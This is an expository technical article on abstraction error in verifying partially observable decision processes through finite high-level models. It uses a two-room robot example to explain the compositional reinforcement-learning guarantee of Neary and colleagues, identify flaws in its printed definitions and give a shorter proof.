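# Abstraction error when a partially observable decision process is verified through a finite high-level model

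## Partially observable processes and finite high-level models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully observe. It suits robot navigation, factory control, logistics and other problems in which sensors give incomplete information. Verifying such a system usually means establishing a probability, for example that a robot reaches its charging station in at least 95 runs out of 100. The full process tends to be too large for this, so engineers compute the probability in a second description of the system that has only a handful of states. This description is called the high-level model, and the original POMDP is called the environment. The abstraction error is the difference between the probability in the high-level model and the true probability in the environment.

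Most of what follows uses one small example. A robot starts in the west room of a two-room flat and has to reach a charging station in the far corner of the east room. The doorway between the rooms is two cells wide, and a pillar stands some way beyond its southern cell. The robot sees only the cells next to it, so most positions look the same to it. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is.

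### States, observations and beliefs

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) defines a POMDP as a tuple $M = (S, A, P, Z, \mathcal{O})$. For the robot, $S$ is the set of cells it can stand in and $A$ is the set of moves. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $Z$ is the set of possible observations (which neighbouring cells are walls), and $\mathcal{O}(s,z)$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s$. Other papers define observations slightly differently. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the observation also depends on the last action. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026), one distribution gives the observation and the next state together.

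The robot chooses its actions using only its history, the record $z_0 a_0 z_1 a_1 \dots z_t$ of observations and actions so far. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each history a probability distribution over the next action. A path is the sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ of actual states and actions, in which every transition has positive probability. Whether the robot reached the charger depends on its path, and many different paths can produce the same history.

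A belief condenses the history into a probability distribution $b$ over the hidden states. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\mathcal{O}(s',z)\sum_{s} P(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid a,b)}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would hit a wall stays put. If the agent is equally likely to be in cells 1, 2 and 4, then moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After another move east without the goal in sight, cell 4 has probability 0.736, because an agent in cell 2 would most likely have walked into the goal. Given the belief, the rest of the history adds no information about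 where the agent is. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so finite models built from beliefs have to leave some out or merge them.

### The probability of reaching a target

For a target set $S_{targ}$, a starting state $s$ and a policy $\pi$, the reachability probability $\mathbb{P}^s_M(\lozenge S_{targ} \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the path eventually enters the target. With a step limit $T$, we write $\mathbb{P}^s_M(\lozenge_{\le T} S_{targ} \mid \pi)$ and count only arrivals within $T$ steps. The limit can change the probability a great deal. If the robot starts three moves from the doorway and keeps heading for it, it eventually arrives with probability 1. The probability that it arrives within three steps is only $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and allowing a fourth step raises this to about 0.948.

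According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), it is undecidable whether the best reachability probability over all policies of a POMDP exceeds a given threshold, meaning that no algorithm answers this correctly for every POMDP. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the verification program Storm, connect this to the infinite set of history-based policies. For POMDPs, Storm returns a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact value. Fixing the policy in advance removes the search over policies but doesn't shrink the environment. If the policy is a neural network that reads camera images, nobody can list the histories it might encounter.

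### What grouping states does to the Markov property

A process has the Markov property if, given the current state and action, knowing more of the past would not change the prediction of the next state. The hidden states of a POMDP have this property by definition, but groups of states usually do not.

Suppose a high-level model of the flat merges the two doorway cells into one state, "doorway". The robot's policy for the east room reaches the charger in time with probability 0.95 from the northern cell, but only 0.75 from the southern cell, where the pillar gets in the way. Suppose also that, of the robots that reach the doorway, 80% of those that started in the northern half of the west room come through the northern cell, compared with 40% of those that started in the southern half. Then a robot in the doorway succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.91$ if it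 started in the north and 0.83 if it started in the south. The probability of success again depends on the past, so no single value is correct for "doorway".

The effect can be far more drastic. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, merge two states from which the same action leads to different places. Which of the two the agent is in depends on the action it took one step earlier, so the probability of a given outcome is 1 after one earlier action and 0 after the other. Any finite Markov model built on such a grouping has to average over the merged states:

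$$\tilde P(\tilde s, a, \tilde s') = \sum_{s \in \tilde s} w(s) \sum_{s' \in \tilde s'} P(s,a,s')$$

The weights $w(s)$ sum to 1 within each group, but the grouping does not determine them. In the flat, the weight of the northern cell could be 0.8 or 0.4, for example, depending on where the robots come from.

*Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics whether an engineer merges states on purpose or a sensor fails to tell them apart. In its example, a point moves around a circle by a quarter turn plus a little noise at each step, and an observer records only which region the point is in. The point can jump from region $A_2$ to region $A_1$, but not if it was in $A_1$ immediately before $A_2$.

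If all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each other group under every action, and earn the same rewards, the grouped process is Markov and loses nothing that matters. This condition is called bisimulation. Volk and colleagues use it to shrink a model of a children's board game by 95% without changing its behaviour. Such exact symmetry is common in games but rare in rooms with pillars. *The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that most transition matrices lose the Markov property under grouping, but the resulting model may still be the best one available for the purpose.

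### Parametric models and model checkers

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP in which the agent can see the state. High-level models are usually MDPs, but engineers often do not know the probabilities when they first draw the model, so they write symbols in their place. A model with such symbols is a parametric MDP, and replacing the symbols with numbers is an instantiation. A parametric MDP with only one action in each state is a parametric Markov chain.

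Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, solve a chain that fits the flat well. From the west room the robot gets to the east room with probability $x$ and otherwise fails for good. From the east room it blunders back west with probability $y$ and otherwise reaches the charger. Writing $p_W$ and $p_E$ for the probability of eventual success from each room gives

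$$p_W = x\,p_E, \qquad p_E = y\,p_W + (1-y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_W = \frac{x(1-y)}{1-xy}.$$

With $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.2$, the robot succeeds with probability about 0.878. The formula covers all parameter values, so it can also be used to find how good each part must be for the whole to meet a requirement.

A probabilistic model checker is a program that does this kind of calculation on finite models with up to millions of states. If the model contains choices, the checker computes the maximal reachability probability over all policies and can return a policy that attains it. Because the agent sees the state, that policy needs no memory. Volk and colleagues model a board game in which players pick fruit according to a die roll and win if they finish before a raven arrives. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314.

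Even this calculation can give a wrong answer. The standard method, value iteration, starts from 0 and improves the estimate from below. Many tools stopped once a round changed the estimate by less than a small threshold. Suppose a state moves to success with probability $10^{-7}$, to failure with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Its true probability of eventual success is one half, but the first round raises the estimate to only $10^{-7}$, so a tool with a threshold of $10^{-6}$ stops there. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes the old stopping rule as unsound for this reason. Interval iteration also computes an upper bound and stops only when the two bounds are close. The paper's implementation has a machine-checked proof of correctness. More computation removes this numerical error, which arises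 within the finite model, but abstraction error is harder to remove.

### Subsystems as options

"Move one cell east" is too fine to be an action in a high-level model of the flat, since the model has no cells. Such models usually use options as actions instead, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. In their example, a robot moves around four rooms, and each option takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits, so that planning proceeds room by room.

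When an option times out after a certain number of steps, its termination depends on the step count as well as the current state. Sutton and colleagues allow for this with semi-Markov options, in which decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

Neary and colleagues adopt the idea for systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and reward. Each of their subsystems is a tuple $c = (\mathcal{I}_c, \mathcal{F}_c, T_c, \pi_c)$ of entry conditions (the environment states in which it may start), exit conditions (the states in which its subtask counts as done), a time limit and a policy. Its success probability from an entry state $s$ is $\mathbb{P}^s_M(\lozenge_{\le T_c}\mathcal{F}_c \mid \pi_c)$. The robot needs two subsystems, one from the west room to the doorway and one from the doorway to the charger, and a meta-policy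 that picks the next subsystem based on the current high-level state. In the high-level model, subsystem $c$ leads to its successor state with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state with probability $1-p_c$. Only one subsystem is available at each stage, so the predicted success probability of the whole task is $p_1 p_2$.

Sutton and colleagues keep a separate prediction for every state in which an option can start, and they show that a plan made with correct predictions achieves its planned value. They add that methods which group states generally cannot guarantee this, even with correct models. Neary and colleagues group states by using one number for all entry states in each $p_c$, and they acknowledge that this number cannot match every entry state exactly.

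### Where the error comes from

Grouping states that behave differently is one source of abstraction error. Suppose an engineer tests the second subsystem equally often from both doorway cells and finds a success rate of 0.85, and suppose the first subsystem succeeds with probability 0.9. The high-level model then predicts $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$, but robots from the southern half of the west room actually succeed with probability $0.9 \times 0.83 = 0.747$. Repeating the test would not remove this error, because 0.85 is the correct rate for equal starts from both cells, and these robots do not enter through the two cells equally often. The engineer lacks the entry distribution, which describes how often the subsystem starts from each of its entry states when the whole system runs.

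Wrongly estimated probabilities are a separate problem, which more data does reduce. For a subsystem with two outcomes, a standard inequality quoted by Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, implies that the success rate over $N$ independent runs misses the true probability by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. By this bound, 738 runs are enough to be within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound requires independent runs, but Starre and colleagues show that when an agent sees only grouped states while gathering data, the outcome of one visit can influence which hidden state it occupies at the next, which makes the samples dependent. They still obtain a guarantee by using inequalities that allow for this dependence.

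Small errors in a model's probabilities can also cause larger errors in its results. Volk and colleagues let each face of the die in their board game have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The best winning probability then ranges from 0.43 to 0.80, depending on whether the die's probabilities are chosen against the players or in their favor.

The remaining source of error is an environment that differs from the one modelled. Kaelbling and colleagues explicitly assume that their planner receives "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". A robot tested in a simulator may encounter a more slippery floor at home than the simulated one, and no number of simulated runs will reveal the difference.

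### Sound bounds and good approximations

Suppose the owner of the flat requires a success probability of at least 0.75. For southern starts, the prediction of 0.765 is less than two percentage points from the true probability, but an engineer who relied on it would accept a system that fails the requirement. A more cautious engineer sets $p_2$ to the worse of the two doorway figures, 0.75, and predicts $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$. This is a poorer approximation but a sound lower bound, since the true probability cannot be below it if its assumptions hold. Neary and colleagues prove more generally that if every $p_c$ is no higher than the subsystem's true success probability from each of its entry states, the success probability predicted by the high-level model is never higher than the true probability for the whole task. They prove this by matching paths in the high-level model with sets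 of paths in the environment.

The sound lower bound of 0.675 is also too loose to certify robots from the northern half, even though they succeed with probability 0.819, comfortably above the requirement. An approximation with a proven limit on its error can give a tighter sound bound. For example, if a prediction of 0.765 is proven to be within 0.02 of the true probability, then 0.745 is a sound lower bound. Banse and colleagues derive a limit of this type on the distance between the true distribution of the state and the one their finite model produces.

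Both kinds of bound are guaranteed only if their assumptions are true. If the real floor is slippery enough to reduce the two doorway figures to 0.85 and 0.65, robots from the southern half succeed with probability 0.657, which is below the lower bound of 0.675.

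## When a path in the high-level model matches a path in the environment

The lower bound of 0.675 for the flat is the product of two worst-case success rates. Multiplying them is valid only if every successful route through the high-level model corresponds to something the robot does at least as often as the model predicts. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proved this for environments in which the agent can see the state. In 2023 Neary and colleagues extended the proof to POMDPs and added a condition on time limits. The printed definitions contain several mistakes, which make a lemma in the proof false for some systems. The theorem is still true, and a shorter proof avoids the faulty definitions.

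### Building the high-level model

The flat's two subsystems are $w$ and $e$. Subsystem $w$ may start in any cell of the west room and is done when the robot stands in either doorway cell. Subsystem $e$ may start in either doorway cell and is done at the charger. So the exit set $\mathcal{F}_w$ is also the entry set $\mathcal{I}_e$.

A collection of subsystems is composable if every pair $c, c'$ in it (including a subsystem paired with itself) satisfies

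$$\mathcal{F}_c \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{c'} \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal{F}_c \cap \mathcal{I}_{c'} = \emptyset.$$

The same subsystems can take over from $c$ wherever it finishes. The flat meets this requirement. Suppose an engineer adds a faster subsystem for the east room that may start only from the northern doorway cell. It could follow $w$ after some successful runs but not others, so the collection would no longer be composable. The engineer could replace $w$ with two subsystems, one for each doorway cell, but each would have fewer target cells than $w$.

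Neary and colleagues also assume that each subsystem's exit set either equals the target set $\mathcal{F}_{targ}$ or does not overlap it, that at least one exit set equals it, and that at least one subsystem can start in the initial state $s_I$.

Each high-level state is a class of equivalent environment states, and $[s]$ is the class that contains $s$. Two environment states are equivalent if they are entry states of exactly the same subsystems and if both or neither lie in the target. The flat has four classes: the west room, the doorway, the charger, and the remaining cells of the east room. Composability puts all exit states of a subsystem $c$ into one class, the successor $succ(c)$, so $succ(w)$ is the doorway and $succ(e)$ is the charger. A run of $c$ leads to $succ(c)$ with probability $p_c$ and otherwise to the failure state $\tilde s_\times$. In each class $\tilde s$ the meta-policy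 can pick only from $\mathcal{C}(\tilde s)$, the set of subsystems that can start there. For the failure state, Neary and colleagues use the class of environment states outside the target and every entry set. In the flat this class is the remaining cells of the east room, an odd choice that causes a problem discussed below.

The meta-policy $\mu(\tilde s, c)$ is the probability of picking subsystem $c$ in high-level state $\tilde s$. It depends only on the class, which the system can determine even with poor sensors, because after a successful run of $c$ the class is always $succ(c)$. The system must still detect that $c$ has succeeded. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism ends a run as soon as the path enters the exit set.

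### The four consistency conditions

A high-level path $\tilde s_0 c_0 \tilde s_1 c_1 \dots \tilde s_m$ lists classes and the subsystems that lead from one to the next. An environment path $s_0 \hat c_0 a_0 s_1 \hat c_1 a_1 \dots s_n$ is much longer, since it lists every state and action, together with the subsystem $\hat c_t$ that is active at each time step $t$. The environment path is consistent with the high-level path if it meets four conditions, given here with the time limits indexed as Neary and colleagues evidently intended:

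1. There are switching times $0 = \tau_0 < \tau_1 < \dots < \tau_m = n$. The active subsystem changes at these times and stays the same in between.
2. The subsystem that takes over at $\tau_i$ is $c_i$.
3. At each $\tau_i$ the environment state lies in $\tilde s_i$, and from $\tau_i$ until just before $\tau_{i+1}$ the path does not visit $\tilde s_{i+1}$.
4. Each run keeps its time limit, so $\tau_{i+1} - \tau_i \le T_{c_i}$.

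Suppose a high-level path uses subsystem $w$ to go from the west room to the doorway and subsystem $e$ to go from there to the charger, with a limit of 5 steps for each. The robot starts in the west room at step 0 and reaches the doorway at step 3 and the charger at step 7. The switching times are therefore 0, 3 and 7, where 7 only marks the end of the path. Subsystem $w$ is active at steps 0 to 2 and $e$ at steps 3 to 6, which is the right order. The robot is in the required place at each switching time and doesn't visit the doorway or the charger early. The two runs take 3 and 4 steps, which is within the limit, so all four conditions hold.

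If the pillar delays the robot and it reaches the charger only at step 9, the switching times are 0, 3 and 9. Conditions 1 to 3 still hold, but $e$ has used 6 steps, so condition 4 fails. The real system would have stopped $e$ at step 8, one step short of the charger. The whole trip took less than the combined limit of 10 steps, but the two steps $w$ left unused do not carry over to $e$.

The 2022 conference version calls such paths "compatible", and its definition has no condition on time limits. Switching times 0, 3 and 9 would therefore satisfy the definition, even though the paper's success probabilities count only arrivals within the limit.

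### Lemma 1: one high-level path at a time

The theorem rests on one assumption about the subsystems. For every subsystem $c$ and every entry state $s \in \mathcal{I}_c$,

$$\sigma_c(s) := \mathbb{P}^s_M(\lozenge_{\le T_c}\mathcal{F}_c \mid \pi_c) \ge p_c.$$

Write $\Gamma_M(\tilde s_0 c_0 \dots \tilde s_m)$ for the set of all environment paths consistent with a given high-level path. Lemma 1 is the inequality

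$$\mathbb{P}_M\big(\Gamma_M(\tilde s_0 c_0 \dots \tilde s_m)\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}_{\tilde M}(\tilde s_0 c_0 \dots \tilde s_m) = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \mu(\tilde s_i, c_i)\, p_{c_i}$$

for every high-level path that starts in $[s_I]$ and avoids the failure state. The proof is by induction on the number of subsystems in the path.

With no subsystems, the high-level path is just the initial class and the environment path is just $s_I$. Both have probability 1.

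Now suppose the inequality holds for the path up to $\tilde s_l$, and add one more subsystem $c_l$. Among the environment paths consistent with the path so far, let $\alpha(s)$ be the fraction (by probability) that end in state $s$. This is the entry distribution of $c_l$ after that particular beginning. The meta-policy picks $c_l$ with probability $\mu(\tilde s_l, c_l)$ wherever in the class the system is, and $c_l$ then succeeds from $s$ with probability $\sigma_{c_l}(s)$. So

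$$\mathbb{P}_M\big(\Gamma_M(\tilde s_0 \dots \tilde s_l c_l \tilde s_{l+1})\big) = \mathbb{P}_M\big(\Gamma_M(\tilde s_0 \dots \tilde s_l)\big)\;\mu(\tilde s_l, c_l) \sum_{s \in \tilde s_l} \alpha(s)\,\sigma_{c_l}(s).$$

The sum is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least $p_{c_l}$, so it is at least $p_{c_l}$. By the induction hypothesis, the probability multiplying the sum is at least the probability of the shorter high-level path. Multiplying the two inequalities gives the result for the longer path.

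For robots from the southern half of the west room, $\alpha$ is 0.4 for the northern doorway cell and 0.6 for the southern one. The weighted average for $e$ is then 0.83, as found earlier. This is above the certified $p_e = 0.75$, so the consistent paths have probability 0.747, compared with 0.675 in the model.

### Why the bound must hold from every entry state

Testing a subsystem on its own does not reveal $\alpha$, which depends on the policies that ran before, the route the meta-policy took, and where in each class the earlier runs ended. Retraining $w$ changes the entry distribution of $e$ even if $e$ itself is unchanged. The induction still works, because an average of numbers that are all at least $p_c$ is at least $p_c$ for any weights. If the number for even one entry state is below $p_c$, some weights make the step fail.

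*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example in which an agent in a nine-room environment has to pass through an intermediate region on its way to the goal. The region overlaps a trap from which the agent cannot escape. The trap is easy to miss because there is a path from the region to the goal. Suppose the region has 100 states, one of which is the trap, and a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.99 from each of the other 99. Testing from uniformly random starts would give a success rate of about 0.98, but if the previous subsystem finished in the trap half of the time, the real rate would be 0.495. The largest $p_c$ that satisfies the theorem's assumption is 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing for routes through this region.

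Ambadkar and colleagues remedy this by redrawing the region. Their program samples runs of the trained policy and removes the starting states from which the policy fails. In the framework of Neary and colleagues, when an entry set shrinks, the exit set of any subsystem leading into it must shrink too, or the collection stops being composable. The earlier subsystem then has the harder task of avoiding the trap, which is appropriate because no other subsystem can avoid it. Sampling may still miss a rare trap, in which case the new region does not satisfy the assumption either.

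### Why each policy must forget what came before

In a POMDP, a policy chooses its actions based on a history, so its success rate from a given state can depend on the history before it reached that state. The factor $\sigma_c(s)$ in the induction is the success rate of a policy that starts in $s$ with an empty history. Neary and colleagues therefore condition the active policy in their path probabilities only on $h_{\tau_i:t}$, the observations and actions since the last switch.

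An implementation can easily break this. Suppose $e$ is a neural network with a memory that finds its way around the pillar by counting the wall cells it has passed. Engineers test it with an empty memory and measure a success probability of 0.75 from the southern doorway cell. If the complete system fails to clear the memory at the switch, the count includes walls from the west room, the robot turns too early, and it may get stuck behind the pillar far more often than in the tests. The measured 0.75 can then no longer be used as a lower bound on the success probability of $e$ in the complete system.

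Carrying the memory over could also help, since a robot that remembers its route can better estimate which doorway cell it is in. To do this, an engineer can treat the memory's contents as part of the environment state. An entry state is then a cell paired with the memory's contents, and $p_c$ has to hold for every pair that may occur at a switch, which is a much larger set to test.

The hidden state also has to include everything that carries over from one run to the next. If a long drive through the west room heats the motors and makes the wheels slip more, "southern doorway cell" is not a complete state, and tests that start there with cold motors overestimate the success rate.

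### Theorem 1: adding up the paths

Theorem 1 has the same assumption as the lemma and concerns the whole task:

$$\mathbb{P}^{s_I}_M(\lozenge \mathcal{F}_{targ} \mid \mu, \pi_{c_1}, \dots, \pi_{c_k}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}^{\tilde s_I}_{\tilde M}(\lozenge \tilde s_g \mid \mu).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of reaching the goal state $\tilde s_g$ in the high-level model, which is the sum of the probabilities of all high-level paths that end on their first visit to $\tilde s_g$. There may be infinitely many of these paths if the meta-policy allows cycles. By Lemma 1, each high-level path has a set of consistent environment paths with at least the same probability, and all of these environment paths end in the target. The sets are disjoint because an environment path records the active subsystem at every step, which determines the switching times and hence the only high-level path it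 can match. The probabilities of the sets therefore add, so the probability of reaching the target in the environment is at least the right-hand side.

The theorem holds for every meta-policy at once, so engineers can certify the subsystems and then use a model checker to choose the meta-policy without repeating any tests.

They can also use the theorem before a single policy exists, by treating each $p_c$ as a requirement that training has to meet. To find suitable requirements, Neary and colleagues minimise $\sum_c p_c$ subject to the condition that some meta-policy reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. Their main unknowns besides the $p_c$ are the numbers $x(\tilde s, c)$, the expected number of times that $c$ runs from $\tilde s$. Every arrival in a class other than the goal and failure states must lead to one more run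 from it:

$$\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}(\tilde s)} x(\tilde s, c) = \mathbb{1}[\tilde s = \tilde s_I] + \sum_{(\tilde s', c')\,:\,succ(c') = \tilde s} x(\tilde s', c')\, p_{c'}.$$

The flat has only one route, so $w$ runs exactly once and $e$ runs $p_w$ times on average. The expected number of arrivals at the charger is $p_w p_e$, which must be at least $1-\delta$. If the requirement is 0.95, the sum is smallest when $p_w = p_e = \sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.975$. In larger models, the products of unknowns make this a bilinear program, which is harder to solve.

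### How loose the bound can be

The true probability of success can be well above the model's prediction. In another task, two subsystems are certified at $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, so the model predicts $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. But the first subsystem might actually succeed with probability 0.95, and the second with probability 0.80 from one entry state and 0.99 from the other. If half of the second subsystem's runs start from each entry state, it succeeds with probability 0.895 overall, and the whole task succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.895 \approx 0.85$.

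Of these 13 percentage points, about 4 come from certifying 0.9 where the true rate is 0.95. If the lower figure was chosen to allow for a small sample, more test runs would recover most of those 4 points. The other 9 come from using the worst entry state for every run. Further tests of the same subsystem won't recover them, because 0.8 is the correct worst case. To recover them, the engineer would have to learn something about the entry distribution or use a model in which success varies with the entry state.

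Small gaps also add up over a long task. If ten subsystems are each certified at 0.95 but succeed with probability 0.97, the model's predicted probability of completing the task is 0.599, while the true probability is 0.737.

A loose bound can also lead a planner to choose the worse route. Suppose an alternative route has a predicted success probability of 0.75 and a true one of 0.76. The model checker would rank it above the route with a predicted probability of 0.72, even though that route's true probability is 0.85. The guarantee of 0.75 still holds for the chosen route.

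### Where the printed definitions go wrong

The following corrections are not from Neary and colleagues. They come from checking the definitions in the 2023 paper against its proof.

The time limit in condition 4, printed as $\tau_i - \tau_{i-1} \le T_{\hat c_{\tau_i}}$, appears to have the wrong index. It compares the number of steps taken by the subsystem that took over at $\tau_{i-1}$ with the limit for the subsystem that takes over at $\tau_i$. Suppose $w$ may use 5 steps and $e$, which follows it, may use only 3. A run of $w$ that takes 4 steps is within its own limit but fails the printed condition because 4 is more than 3. For the last run, the printed limit is undefined, since no subsystem takes over at the end of the path. The sentence after the formula in the paper describes the intended condition, that each subsystem finishes within its own limit. The paper's example doesn't reveal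 the error because both subsystems have a limit of 5 steps.

Condition 3 causes a more serious problem. Suppose the flat has a third subsystem $r$, which drives the robot from any cell of the west room to the middle of that room. The collection is still composable, and $succ(r)$ is the west room. For the high-level step that runs $r$ from the west room to the west room, condition 3 requires the robot to be both in the west room and not in it at the start of the run. No environment path can do this, so the consistent set is empty and has probability 0. The high-level path has positive probability, so Lemma 1 is false for it. Condition 1 similarly rules out picking the same subsystem twice in a row, because it requires the active subsystem to change at each switch.

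To see how much of the guarantee this affects, suppose the meta-policy picks $r$ and $w$ with probability one half each whenever the robot is in the west room, and let $p_r = 0.98$. The model's success probability $v$ satisfies $v = 0.5 \times 0.675 + 0.5 \times 0.98\,v$, so $v \approx 0.662$. The printed proof covers only the path on which the meta-policy never picks $r$, which has probability 0.338 in the model.

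Condition 3 puts the switch in the wrong place when a subsystem's exit set is smaller than its successor class. Suppose $w$ finishes only in the northern doorway cell, while $e$ can still start from either doorway cell, and the two cells still form one class. If the robot enters the southern cell at step 3 and moves to the northern one at step 4, the system switches at step 4. Condition 3 rejects this path because the robot was in the doorway class at step 3. It accepts a path on which $e$ takes over in the southern cell at step 3, which never happens in the real system. The published induction step has the same mismatch, since it uses the probability of reaching the class $\tilde s_{l+1}$ instead of the probability of reaching the exit set. A corrected condition 3 would require $s_{\tau_{i+1}}$ to be the first state in $\mathcal{F}_{c_i}$ that the path visits after $c_i$ takes over.

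The failure state raises a different problem, because the failure class does not match the states in which a subsystem has failed. If $w$ runs out of time, the robot is usually still in the west room, which is the initial class, not the failure class. Conversely, a robot crossing the east room on its way to the charger is in the failure class although nothing has gone wrong. The printed formula, read from left to right, also puts the target states in the failure class, but the sentence next to it excludes them. If no other subsystem could start from a subsystem's exit states, that subsystem would have the failure class as its successor, and the transition function would then assign both $p_c$ and $1-p_c$ to the same transition.

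In their later work with a ground robot, *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) avoid all this. Their model has an additional failure state that represents a failed run instead of a place. The model enters it only when the task has failed, for example because a subtask policy did not hand over control within its maximum time. However, their restatement of the theorem introduces another gap. It requires each subtask policy to reach its exit set with probability at least $p_c$, but sets no time limit. In the earlier example of the robot three moves from the doorway, a policy that was certain to arrive eventually arrived within three steps only 73% of the time. If the real system stops a policy after a fixed time, $p_c$ must bound its success within that time.

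Two slips in the path probabilities are easier to fix. The printed product for a high-level path includes a factor for a subsystem $c_m$, which would run after the path has ended. The formula for an environment path leaves out the meta-policy's choice at time 0, so if the meta-policy picks each of two initial subsystems with probability one half, the probabilities of all paths sum to 2. This formula also uses observations that the path does not record, so a complete version would multiply by their probabilities and sum over them.

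### A shorter proof by counting runs

A proof that counts subsystem runs needs neither switching times nor consistent paths. In both versions of the framework, the system reaches the target, by definition, when a subsystem whose exit set is $\mathcal{F}_{targ}$ runs and completes its subtask, and the proof relies on this definition. The proof treats failure as a separate state, as in the ground-robot paper.

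For a high-level state $\tilde s$, let $V_k(\tilde s)$ be the probability that the model reaches the goal from $\tilde s$ within $k$ subsystem runs. For an environment state $s$ in which the meta-policy is about to choose, let $W_k(s)$ be the probability that the real system reaches the target within $k$ runs. Both are 1 if the goal or target has already been reached, and otherwise $V_0$ and $W_0$ are 0. Let $q_c(s,s')$ be the probability that $c$, started in $s$ with an empty history, finishes successfully in exit state $s'$ within its time limit. The sum of $q_c(s,s')$ over all exit states is $\sigma_c(s)$. Splitting off the first run gives, for all states outside the goal and the target,

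$$V_{k+1}(\tilde s) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}(\tilde s)} \mu(\tilde s, c)\, p_c\, V_k(succ(c)),$$

$$W_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}([s])} \mu([s], c) \sum_{s' \in \mathcal{F}_c} q_c(s,s')\, W_k(s').$$

The claim is that $W_k(s) \ge V_k([s])$ for every $k$ and every such $s$. For $k = 0$ the two sides are equal. If the claim holds for $k$, then every exit state $s'$ of $c$ satisfies $W_k(s') \ge V_k(succ(c))$, because composability puts all exit states of $c$ into the class $succ(c)$. Therefore

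$$\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{F}_c} q_c(s,s')\, W_k(s') \;\ge\; \sigma_c(s)\, V_k(succ(c)) \;\ge\; p_c\, V_k(succ(c)).$$

Weighting by the meta-policy and summing over $c$ gives the claim for $k+1$. As $k$ grows, both sequences rise towards the probabilities for an unlimited number of runs. Setting $s = s_I$ then gives Theorem 1.

This version uses the same assumptions as before and allows subsystem $r$, repeated choices of the same subsystem, and exit sets smaller than their successor classes. The last inequality requires the bound $p_c$ to hold from every entry state. $q_c$ depends on $s$ alone only if the policy's history restarts at each switch and $s$ fully describes the environment's state.

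Subsystem $r$ may start in the middle of the west room, where its subtask is already done. By the definition of $\lozenge_{\le T}$, it succeeds there in zero steps with probability 1. However, the implementation may check for an exit only after the robot's first move. The robot may then leave the middle and fail to return in time, so the engineer has to measure $\sigma_r$ under that rule.

The guarantee also holds for a system that tries again after a timeout. For example, a robot that times out in the west room could start $w$ again. Such a system behaves exactly like the original until a subsystem first times out, and after that, retrying can only raise its chance of success. Theorem 1 does not account for this possible increase because the model treats every timeout as final.

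### No upper bound, and nothing about the time between switches

The system can meet a requirement even when the model's prediction falls short of it. In the example above, the requirement is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.72, but the system's true success probability is 0.85. An upper bound would need numbers $u_c$ that are at least as high as the subsystem's success probability from every entry state. The induction on runs then works with all inequalities reversed, provided that reaching the target still means completing a subsystem whose exit set is the target. If driving across the charger during another subsystem's run also counted as success, the true probability could exceed this bound.

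The theorem also covers only where each run starts, where it ends and whether it ends in time. A robot that scrapes along the pillar and knocks over a lamp on its way to the charger counts as a success if it arrives within the limit. Engineers can make a collision count as a failure by changing the environment model so that a collision puts the robot into a state it can never leave. Reaching the exit set then implies that no collision happened, and $p_c$ becomes a bound on reaching it without a collision. Neary and colleagues mention a more general version, in which extra states track a more complicated requirement so that satisfying it amounts to reaching a target. The theorem then applies unchanged, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the engineer thought to include.

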